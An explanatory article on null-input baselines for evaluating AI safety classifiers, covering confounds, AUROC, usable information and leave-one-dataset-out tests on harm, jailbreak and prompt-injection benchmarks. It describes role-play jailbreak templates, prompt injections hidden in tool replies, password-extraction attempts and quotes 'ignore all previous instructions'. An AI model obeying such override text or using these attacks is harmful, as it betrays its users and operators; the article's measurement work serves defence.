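# Null-input baselines for safety classifier benchmarks

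## How safety classifiers are scored and how a score can mislead

A null-input baseline is a control experiment for a benchmark. The experimenter removes the part of every test item that should determine its label, runs a classifier on what remains, and records how well it does. The control matters for safety classifiers, which label an AI model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, because developers compare and choose them largely by their benchmark scores. A company that runs a chatbot can use such a classifier to screen users' requests, the model's answers, or both.

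### What a safety classifier reads and returns

Most safety classifiers for language models take one of three forms: a guard model, a prompted language model or a probe.

A guard model is a language model trained further on labelled examples, solely for moderation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The model reads a numbered list of forbidden categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the conversation. It returns the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the categories that the text violates. The probability that the model gives to that first word can also be used as a score when a yes or no is too coarse. The newer guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) choose among safe,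 controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether to treat controversial cases as safe or unsafe.

A prompted language model needs no special training. A developer sends a general-purpose model a detection prompt and the text to be classified, then uses a program to extract the verdict from the reply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used three Gemini models this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the reply is already a decision, there is no threshold to adjust afterwards. Some models are hybrids, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which was trained for classification but takes whatever policy a developer supplies along with the text, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning.

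A probe does not take text as its input. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for each token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that somebody trains on those numbers while the language model itself stays frozen. In the simplest version training finds one weight vector **w**, and a prompt of *n* tokens gets the score

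score = (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / *n*

where **x**ⱼ is the activation vector at token *j*, taken from one chosen layer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the prompt. Probes are cheap, since the model under watch computes its activations anyway.

Guard models and probes both learn from labelled examples. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier trained this way is never given the policy that the labellers applied, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Anything the unsafe examples share can therefore affect the classifier's decision, whether or not the policy mentions it.

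### Where the test items come from

Scoring a classifier requires items with known labels. Harmful requests are scarce in ordinary traffic, so benchmark builders usually take them from a collection written or gathered for the purpose, take harmless items from elsewhere, and merge the two. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, pooled 79,331 items from four public collections to compare 14 guard models. After their filtering, three of the collections supplied only harmful items, and all 35,938 harmless items came from the fourth. They list this among the study's limitations and report that the models' ranking stays consistent when they analyse the fourth collection, which has both kinds of item, separately from the rest. The arrangement is common. Of the 17 datasets on which Fomin (2026) tested probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*, 11 held items of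 only one label.

A difference in origin can also be harder to see. Chat models with safety training seldom write harmful answers, so the Qwen Team used base models, which lack that training, to generate unsafe responses for its guard models' training data. Safe and unsafe answers in such a set may differ in writing style as well as harmfulness.

After the merging comes the split. The builder shuffles the items and sets some aside, so that the classifier learns from a training set and earns its score on a test set that it has never met. Inan and colleagues divided their 13,997 annotated examples at random, three parts for training to one for evaluation. Many projects reserve a further portion, the validation set, for choosing the threshold; otherwise they would be tuning it on the very items that produce the published score. (Someone who only wants to compare finished guard models can skip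 the training set and run them all on the test items.)

Held-out testing protects against memorisation, because a classifier that had merely stored its training prompts would label those perfectly but score poorly on the new prompts in the test set.

### Accuracy, false-positive rate and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly, so it depends on the mix of items. If 950 of 1,000 items are harmless, a program that labels every item "harmless" is 95% accurate but misses all 50 harmful ones. Papers therefore tend to report results for harmless and harmful items separately. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags.

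Both rates change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests. Qwen's "controversial" label works as a coarse threshold. When Harsh and colleagues counted controversial verdicts as unsafe instead of safe, the model's recall rose from 46.75% to 83.97%, which moved it from tenth place to first in their ranking by recall. Its precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) fell from 89.12% to 68.79%.

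AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a classifier without fixing a threshold. (Some papers write AUC.) Draw one harmful and one harmless item at random. AUROC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ · P(*s*₊ = *s*₋)

where *s*₊ is the score of the harmful item and *s*₋ that of the harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and pure chance gives 0.5. The curve in the name plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold sweeps from high to low, and the area beneath it equals this probability. Because every comparison pairs a harmful item with a harmless one, AUROC does not shift merely because harmless items outnumber harmful ones ten to one.

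It also doesn't show how a particular threshold will perform on new material. The false-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless items, so it means little unless the reader knows which ones were used. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports rates of 29% to 42% for benign prompts that sound harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a probe's threshold was set using harmful requests from one collection, AdvBench, and harmless ones from another, XSTest. For a Llama model, the same threshold then blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

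### Confounds, artifacts and shortcuts

If the harmful and harmless items in a benchmark differ in some way besides harm, a classifier can score well by detecting that difference. The content of an item is the part that should decide its label. A confound is any other property that varies with the label, such as length, formatting, or a stock opening sentence. The word has a stricter meaning in causal statistics, where a confounder is a common cause of two things that therefore occur together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, favors the stricter meaning but notes that most machine-learning papers use the word loosely. The looser meaning is enough for judging a benchmark, since a correlation with the label can inflate a score whatever its cause.

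An artifact is a confound that comes from how a dataset was built, and that a better dataset could lack. The survey's running example is the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. If only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature, the signature is an artifact. Watery backgrounds are a confound but not an artifact, because waterbirds do spend more time near water and a representative sample would reflect that.

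Unlike confounds and artifacts, which are properties of data, a shortcut is a property of a classifier whose decisions rest on a confound rather than on the content. A classifier can ignore a confound in a dataset, so finding the confound doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. But training gives the classifier little reason to ignore it, because correct labels are rewarded however the classifier reaches them. When the confound is easier to learn than the content, the classifier tends to learn the confound. To keep its guard model from treating the verb "make" as a sign of danger, the Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar structure, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake".

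A prompted language model has not been trained on the benchmark's training set, so it cannot have learned an artifact there. It may still associate certain features of a prompt with harm, for instance role-play openings with attempts to get around a model's safety training, and these associations can happen to match the benchmark's labels.

Held-out testing does not expose a shortcut, because a random split spreads the confound evenly across the training and test sets. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy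 fell to chance, so it had learned a rule about corners. A rule about shape would also have passed the first test, and so would a rule that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A score on test pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures cannot show which of these rules the network learned.

Collecting more items in the same way does not correct an inflated score; it only makes the estimate of that score more precise. Cross-validation, which repeats the random split several times and averages the results, does not correct it either, because every split has the same confound in both the training and test data.

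### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark holds 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The harmful ones come from a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Of these, 450 open with the same role-play template, a few sentences telling the model to play a character who has no rules. The harmless prompts come from everyday chat logs, where 25 users pasted in the same template for fun.

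| Invented benchmark | Opens with the template | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A rule that labels a prompt "harmful" if it contains the template and "harmless" otherwise gives its answer regardless of the request. It correctly labels 450 harmful and 475 harmless prompts, or 925 of the 1,000. That is an accuracy of 92.5%, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

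To compute the rule's AUROC, we give each prompt a score of 1 if it contains the template and 0 if it doesn't. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The harmful prompt scores higher in 450 × 475 = 213,750 pairs. The two prompts tie in (450 × 25) + (50 × 475) = 35,000 pairs, which count half, so the AUROC is (213,750 + 17,500) / 250,000 = 0.925. This equals the accuracy, as it always does for a yes-or-no rule on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

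If the prompts are split at random into a training half and a test half, each half will hold roughly 225 harmful prompts with the template and a dozen harmless ones. A classifier that learns the template rule from the training half will score about 92.5% on the test half too. Matching scores on halves that share no prompts usually indicate that a classifier has not simply memorised its examples, but this one has still learned nothing about harm.

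The same rule performs at chance on a second invented benchmark, where 300 of the 500 harmful prompts and 300 of the 500 harmless ones open with the template. It classifies 300 harmful and 200 harmless prompts correctly, or 500 out of 1,000. Its recall and false-positive rate are both 60%, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose a guard model scores 94% on the first benchmark. It might read every request and err on 60 of them, or it might follow the template almost everywhere and get right only 15 of the 75 prompts on which the template misleads. The score can't distinguish these two models, which would behave very differently once users stopped writing prompts in the benchmark's style. Knowing that following the template alone scores 92.5% helps, but in this example the template was easy to see. A real benchmark may have a confound that nobody has thought to look for, or several at once. A null-input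 baseline provides a more general check by measuring how much of the score remains when the content is removed.

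## What a null-input baseline measures

### The removal map and the residue

The experimenter first decides what counts as content. A removal map is a rule *r* that removes the content from an input *x* and returns the residue *r*(*x*). For the invented jailbreak benchmark, the map could delete each user's request and keep the role-play template, if there is one. For photographs, it could keep only the file size and format, and for speech recordings, only the silence before the first word.

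The rule for removing content must apply to every item in the same way, regardless of its label. If someone blacked out the dangerous passages but left the harmless prompts whole, the gaps would reveal the labels, and the baseline would measure the effect of the redaction.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps: choose the part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. In symbols,

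baseline(*r*, *V*) = score of *f* on the pairs (*r*(*x*), *y*) in the test set

where *y* is the label and *f* is the classifier that training picks from a family *V*, using the pairs (*r*(*x*), *y*) in the training set. The family is the set of classifiers that the experimenter is prepared to train, such as every logistic regression on text length or every fine-tuned version of one neural network. The score can be accuracy or AUROC. Anyone who tries several families should choose among them on the validation set.

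Papers use several names for this control, and the general one is "partial-input baseline". Hypothesis-only, metadata-only and request-only baselines are named after the part of the input that remains. For example, a request-only baseline tries to predict whether a chatbot's answer was harmful from the user's request alone. A blind baseline usually lacks the image. The weakness that these baselines expose also has several names. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics", but uses "hypothesis-only bias" itself.

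### When the residue is the same for every item

If the removal map turns every item into the same empty string, a classifier gives every item the same score, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. Every harmful item then ties with every harmless one, and since ties count half, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The classifier must also give every item the same label, so the best accuracy it can reach is the majority share, the proportion of items with the most common label.

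A baseline with a literally null input measures only a benchmark's mix of labels. The baseline can exceed chance only if removing the content leaves something that differs between items. If every photograph becomes the same grey image and nothing else remains, the AUROC is 0.5. If each grey image keeps the original photograph's dimensions, the AUROC may be higher, and any excess comes from the dimensions.

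### Questions without pictures, hypotheses without premises

The method became familiar through tasks whose inputs have two parts. In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. *VQA* (2015) introduced a large dataset for this task and tested models given only one of the two. A network given only the question answered 50.39% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 57.75% for a version given both. A network given only the photograph answered 28.13% correctly, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time (29.66%).

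People got 83.30% of the answers right when they saw the picture and 40.81% when they didn't, which was lower than the question-only network's score. The network had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same collection, so it could learn which answers tended to follow which wordings, including patterns that people could not have guessed from common sense alone.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that a question-only model scored 48.21%, while always giving the most common answer scored 27.38%. The model did this well partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked, for example, whether there was a clock tower unless they could see one. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is 87% accurate. Goyal and colleagues then collected similar pictures with different answers to the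 same questions, and a question-only model trained and tested on the enlarged set scored 43.01%.

The other well-known case comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build the Stanford dataset, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

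The crowd workers habitually added "no" or "nobody" to write contradictions, replaced specific nouns with general ones to write hypotheses that followed from the premise, and added a purpose or cause to write neutral hypotheses, which neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it. The worked example in their instructions used similar changes, turning two dogs into "animals" and having some puppies run "to catch a stick". Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

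In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the majority share on six, including SNLI, where it scored 69.00%. On the other four it gave every item the most common label, so its accuracy equaled the majority share. One of those four was ADD-1, whose sentence pairs differ by a single adjective. The network scored 85.27% there, higher than on SNLI, even though it had found nothing in the hypotheses to exploit. Hypothesis-only accuracies therefore mean little unless they are reported with the majority share.

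| Benchmark | Part the model received | Constant answer | Residue only | Best full-input result in the same paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Question | 27.38% | 48.21% | 60.36% | Goyal and colleagues |
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Hypothesis | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SPR | Hypothesis | 65.44% | 86.57% | 80.6% | Poliak and colleagues |
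| ADD-1 | Hypothesis | 85.27% | 85.27% | 92.2% | Poliak and colleagues |

The choice of model family made a modest difference on SNLI. Feng and colleagues got 70.10% from the hypotheses alone using BERT, a much stronger language model than fastText. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same weakness in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's. Language models also write a good deal of the material in safety datasets.

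A safety prompt is often a single text that isn't already divided into premise and hypothesis. Someone has to decide where the request ends and the surrounding text begins, and two reasonable people might divide it differently.

### The residue in bits

Accuracy depends on the mix of labels, and AUROC ignores how confident a classifier is. Information theory offers a scale on which zero always means that the residue is useless. The entropy H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the item, and it equals 1 bit when half of the items are harmful. The mutual information between label and residue is the drop in that uncertainty once the residue is known:

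I(*Y*; *r*(*X*)) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *r*(*X*))

Suppose the residue for the invented benchmark with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts records only whether a prompt opens with the template. Of the 475 prompts that do, 450 are harmful, which leaves 0.297 bits of uncertainty about each one's label. Of the 525 that don't, 50 are harmful, which leaves 0.454 bits. The average is 0.475 × 0.297 + 0.525 × 0.454, or about 0.38 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits, so knowing whether a prompt opens with the template removes more than half of the uncertainty about its label. In the other invented benchmark, where 300 prompts of each kind open with the template, the mutual information is 0 bits.

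Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real classifier has. If every harmful prompt has 50 words, while half of the harmless ones have 10 and half have 90, then length completely determines the label and carries 1 bit of information about it. A logistic regression on length still scores an AUROC of 0.5, because its predicted probability of harm can only rise or only fall as prompts get longer. A decision tree with two splits classifies every prompt correctly.

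Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes the observer into account. For a family *V*, write *f*[*r*(*x*)](*y*) for the probability that classifier *f* assigns to the correct label *y* after receiving the residue, and *f*[null](*y*) for the probability that it assigns after receiving nothing. Then

H_V(*Y* | null) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[null](*y*) over all *f* in *V*

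H_V(*Y* | *r*(*X*)) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*r*(*x*)](*y*) over all *f* in *V*

and the usable information in the residue is

I_V(*r*(*X*) → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | null) − H_V(*Y* | *r*(*X*))

"Null" in these formulas means the truly empty input, which always gives an AUROC of 0.5. A null-input baseline in bits is the improvement the residue brings over that empty input. In the example with prompt lengths, usable information is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for the decision tree. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations inside neural networks, which may encode a label in a form too tangled for a simple classifier to extract.

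The definition has one technical condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a classifier in the family can make a prediction from some input, the family must also contain a classifier that makes that same prediction for every input. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, because the family always includes classifiers that ignore the residue. Usable information equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, and it is zero for any family if the residue and label are independent.

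Unlike mutual information about the label, it can increase when an input is processed, because processing can make existing information easier to use, as decrypting a message does. Deleting part of an input is also processing, so a classifier may do better on what remains than on the whole input, and the full-input score is not an upper limit for the baseline. In the table above, the hypothesis-only model on SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, beats the best published system by six percentage points.

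*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates usable information by training two copies of a model. One receives the inputs, and the other always receives an empty string, so it can learn only how common each label is. The estimate is the average difference between the log-probabilities the two copies assign to the correct labels of held-out items. Replacing the inputs with residues turns this method into a null-input baseline.

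With BERT on SNLI, hypotheses alone gave between 0.55 and 0.59 bits on average for each of the three labels, and full pairs gave between 1.06 and 1.31. Premises alone gave almost nothing (−0.02 to 0.03 bits). Premises vary a great deal, but workers wrote a hypothesis for each label for every premise, so knowing the premise does not help predict the label.

The same calculation works for single items. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise information of an item as log₂ *f*′[*r*(*x*)](*y*) − log₂ *f*[null](*y*), where *f*′ is the model trained on inputs (residues, in this case) and *f* the one trained on empty strings. For the invented benchmark with the lopsided template:

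| Prompts | Number | Probability given to the correct label | Pointwise information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with template | 450 | 0.947 | +0.92 bits |
| Harmless, without template | 475 | 0.905 | +0.86 bits |
| Harmful, without template | 50 | 0.095 | −2.39 bits |
| Harmless, with template | 25 | 0.053 | −3.25 bits |

The average over all 1,000 prompts is again 0.62 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means a model would do better to ignore the input. The template is misleading on the 75 prompts with negative values, so they are good test items for a classifier that may have learned to follow the template.

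A classifier used without retraining can also have a negative average, because it cannot fall back on a constant prediction. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven prompted models complete images and texts from two safety benchmarks, using 15 wordings of the instruction. When they averaged the scores over the wordings, the mean AUROC was 0.731, well above the 0.5 of a constant. On one benchmark, though, a constant probability of 0.403 had a lower average loss (the −log of the probability given to the correct label) than the averaged scores of five of the seven models. The models ranked items better than chance but were overconfident, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

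### A leak in the benchmark and a shortcut in the classifier

All the baselines described so far train a new classifier on the residue. Such a retrained baseline measures the dataset, so its result does not apply to any particular guard model.

A frozen ablation runs an existing classifier, with its weights unchanged, on inputs whose content has been removed, so the result describes that classifier. For example, a developer could delete the requests from the jailbreak benchmark and check whether a finished guard model's scores for the bare templates and blank prompts still match the labels.

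The two tests answer different questions, since a benchmark can leak its labels without a given classifier making use of the leak.

| | The classifier relies on the residue | The classifier ignores the residue |
|---|---|---|
| **The residue predicts the label** | Retrained baseline above chance; frozen ablation above chance | Retrained baseline above chance; frozen ablation at chance |
| **The residue does not predict the label** | Both at chance, though the classifier's outputs change with the residue | Both at chance, and the outputs stay the same |

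A retrained baseline distinguishes the rows of this table, provided that its model family can use whatever information the residue contains. A frozen ablation identifies the top left cell, where the benchmark leaks and the classifier exploits the leak, inflating the published score. It would show whether the guard model that scored 94% in the earlier example relies on the requests or the template. Deleting the requests should lower the model's AUROC to about 0.5 if it relies on them, but leave it near 0.925 if it follows the template almost everywhere.

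Neither test detects the case in the bottom left cell if the experimenter looks only at AUROC. On the second invented benchmark, a guard model that follows the template would still flag every bare template and pass every blank, but this shortcut wouldn't raise its score. To detect the shortcut, the experimenter has to compare the model's outputs, for instance its flag rates with and without the template.

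The choice of test can depend on how much computation it requires. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained new models to measure broad attributes of the input, such as word order or the hypothesis alone. Finding the individual words that helped predict labels would have required a new model for each word, so they deleted each word and reran a model they had already trained. On a dataset of abusive posts, deleting certain slurs raised the model's average loss on the hate speech that contained them by more than 3 bits.

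Gururangan and colleagues linked the dataset to particular classifiers in another way. They split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only model got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong, then tested three leading full-input models on each part. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the other two showed gaps at least as wide. Some hard items may be difficult for other reasons, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the shortcut. But this method uses complete inputs, whereas a frozen ablation gives a classifier inputs unlike any in its training data, and its response to a bare template may be erratic.

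### Controls that resemble it

One control used in research on probes changes the labels but not the inputs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from a language model's activations or learns the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe again on these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

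A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's, because the network would have learned almost any labelling.

Others have disputed what the control isolates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task would only memorise, so the task imitates a language task poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a language model with random weights and accuracy dropped substantially, so the score must depend on the activations as well as the probe.

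A control task measures how well a probe can learn meaningless labels. A null-input baseline keeps the true labels and tests whether they can be predicted from a part of the input that shouldn't determine them. A probe with perfect selectivity could still be relying on a template, because the template does correlate with harm within the dataset.

The methods can be combined. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate hidden states that "recover" from ones that fail, but they could do so partly by detecting each state's position and predicting the success rate there. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. This keeps position as predictive as before but removes the label's link with everything else, so the control probe's score is close to a null-input baseline for position.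 The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another.

Content-free calibration looks much more like a frozen ablation. A language model with a fixed prompt often favours one answer before it receives any input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, followed by the string "N/A" in place of a third review. The model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. To correct this bias, they divide each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input. A review that the model rates 60% positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label changes to negative. Across their tasks, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

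This procedure adjusts a model using a few dummy inputs and needs no benchmark or labels. A frozen ablation, by contrast, keeps each item's own residue and compares the resulting scores with the labels. With two possible answers and a fixed prompt, the procedure's correction multiplies every item's odds by the same number, so the order of the items and the AUROC don't change.

The term "null-input baseline" is easy to confuse with calibration terminology, because *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) calls its dummy inputs "null-input prompts". A filler that looks empty to the experimenter may still affect the classifier's output. *Batch Calibration* (2023), from the same line of work, reports that when "N/A" replaces both sentences of a pair, the model is biased towards predicting that one follows from the other, perhaps because the two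 are identical.

Simple baselines on the full text are also similar to null-input baselines, but they can still use content. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, cannot follow an argument, but it can detect the word "bomb" in a request. Whether a baseline is null-input depends on the removal map, not on how simple the classifier is. Gururangan and colleagues' word counts qualify because they covered only the hypothesis, and they would not qualify if they had also covered the premise.

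It can be hard to tell a shortcut from a legitimate signal. In the hate-speech data that Ethayarajh and colleagues studied, the full posts gave BERT 0.724 bits of usable information about the label, and 0.490 bits remained after every word was removed except about 50 slurs and other potentially offensive terms. This is no problem for a reader who thinks the label is about slurs, but a reader who cares about hateful posts without slurs will conclude that the benchmark barely tests for them.

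*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports several of these controls on one dataset of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The paper uses them to test probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, which fell to 0.515 with shuffled labels. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

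Only the length figure was computed without any of the prompts' wording. The 0.993 figure reflects both format and content, but the words that distinguished the two sets were "choice" and "choices" for testing prompts and "write" and "message" for deployment prompts, because the testing prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts came from real users. Noël presents this as a finding about the dataset and makes no claim from it about what the models represent.

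The term "null model" comes from a different experiment, which tests automatic judges. Many chatbot benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. A null model is a program that gives the same answer to every question, and its designer words that answer to win high grades from the judge. If it succeeds, the judge is easy to fool. This trick does not work on a benchmark with fixed labels, where a classifier that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever that score is.

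## Templates, wording and dataset of origin in text benchmarks

A null-input baseline for text requires a boundary between the harmful request and the text around it. Some benchmarks have this boundary because a program assembled each item from parts. InjecAgent, one of the 18 public datasets on which Fomin trained probes, contains prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for a user. Each item consists of a user's ordinary request, the agent's call to a software tool, and the tool's reply, which contains the attacker's instruction. An experimenter can remove exactly that instruction, leaving the user's request, the tool definitions and the rest of the reply as residue.

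Mosscap is a collection of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Fomin placed each attempt after the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), which tells the model to guard the password LIGHTHOUSE, so every item has the same residue. Within Mosscap, this text does not help predict the label because it never varies. In the merged benchmark, it marks about 10,000 items, all of them harmful, so the system prompt alone is enough to predict their label.

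Other datasets, such as AdvBench, consist of bare requests with no wrapper, so removing the subject matter leaves only the number of words, the punctuation, the language and stock phrasing. Stock phrasing is the hardest of these to classify as residue or subject matter. "How to make a" seems to be residue, since "cake" or "bomb" could follow, but "ignore all previous instructions" is part of what makes a prompt injection an injection. Length is the easiest to test, and a length-only baseline gives a minimum score against which to compare more elaborate baselines. Whole formats can also differ, as in Noël's data on evaluation awareness.

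### How much the source alone gives away

Any of these properties can identify the dataset an item came from, and in a merged benchmark the dataset often determines the label. Fomin's pool holds 105,034 items from 17 datasets, counting one very small dataset as part of Mosscap. Of these items, 47% are labelled harmful, which covers requests for forbidden content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. Six of the datasets contain only harmful items and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises an email from the Enron corpus can therefore label it harmless without assessing what it asks for.

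The published dataset sizes and label shares are enough to calculate how well a rule could do using only each item's dataset of origin. Giving every item the most common label in its dataset would correctly label all 64,042 items from the single-label datasets and about 30,400 of the 40,992 items from the other six. Overall accuracy would be about 90%, compared with 53% for labeling everything "harmless". Scoring each item by the share of harmful items in its dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

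This rule is a null-input baseline that uses only the name of the dataset. No prompt contains that name, but a classifier can usually predict it from a language model's activations. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify each item's dataset from the same activations that the harm probe used, and it was right 89.1% of the time. On a second representation of the prompts, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

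### Holding out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The experimenter trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The training data then contains none of the test dataset's templates, formatting or typical phrasing, unless another dataset shares them.

Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on one activation vector per prompt, taken from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. With each dataset held out in turn, the AUROC over the pooled predictions was 0.912, lower than the 0.97 that knowing only each prompt's source would give on the merged benchmark. Probes on three other language models showed the same pattern, with cross-validated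 AUROCs of 0.998 or 0.999 and held-out AUROCs from 0.829 for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, to 0.920 for the largest, Gemma-3-27B.

The loss varied a great deal between datasets. For the six with official test sets, Fomin compared the accuracy of a probe that had trained on the same source with that of a probe that had not:

| Dataset | Share of harmful items | Source in training | Source held out | Gap in points |
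|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little. The gap on jayavibhav is too large for sampling to explain. The source alone cannot explain it either, because half of that dataset's items are harmful, so knowing that an item comes from it does not help predict the label. The probe must have learned something from jayavibhav that it did not learn from the other sixteen datasets. That could be an artifact, such as a phrase the builders used only in their attacks, or real knowledge of a kind of attack that the other datasets lack. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on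 five of the six mixed datasets, and Fomin concludes that single-label datasets are not the whole explanation.

Removing a dataset from training can reverse a shortcut, as with Enron. Without Enron's harmless emails, many of the emails left in the training data are attacks, because LLMail supplies nearly 10,000 malicious ones and BIPIA embeds instructions in emails, code and tables. The probe trained on this data flagged 17.4% of Enron's messages. The email format is an obvious possible cause, but Fomin does not trace the errors to it.

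Accuracy on the harmful-only datasets is the same as recall, and it ranged from 98.9% on InjecAgent to 42.8% on HarmBench. A dataset's apparent type did not predict recall well. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The results also did not hold across language models, since a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

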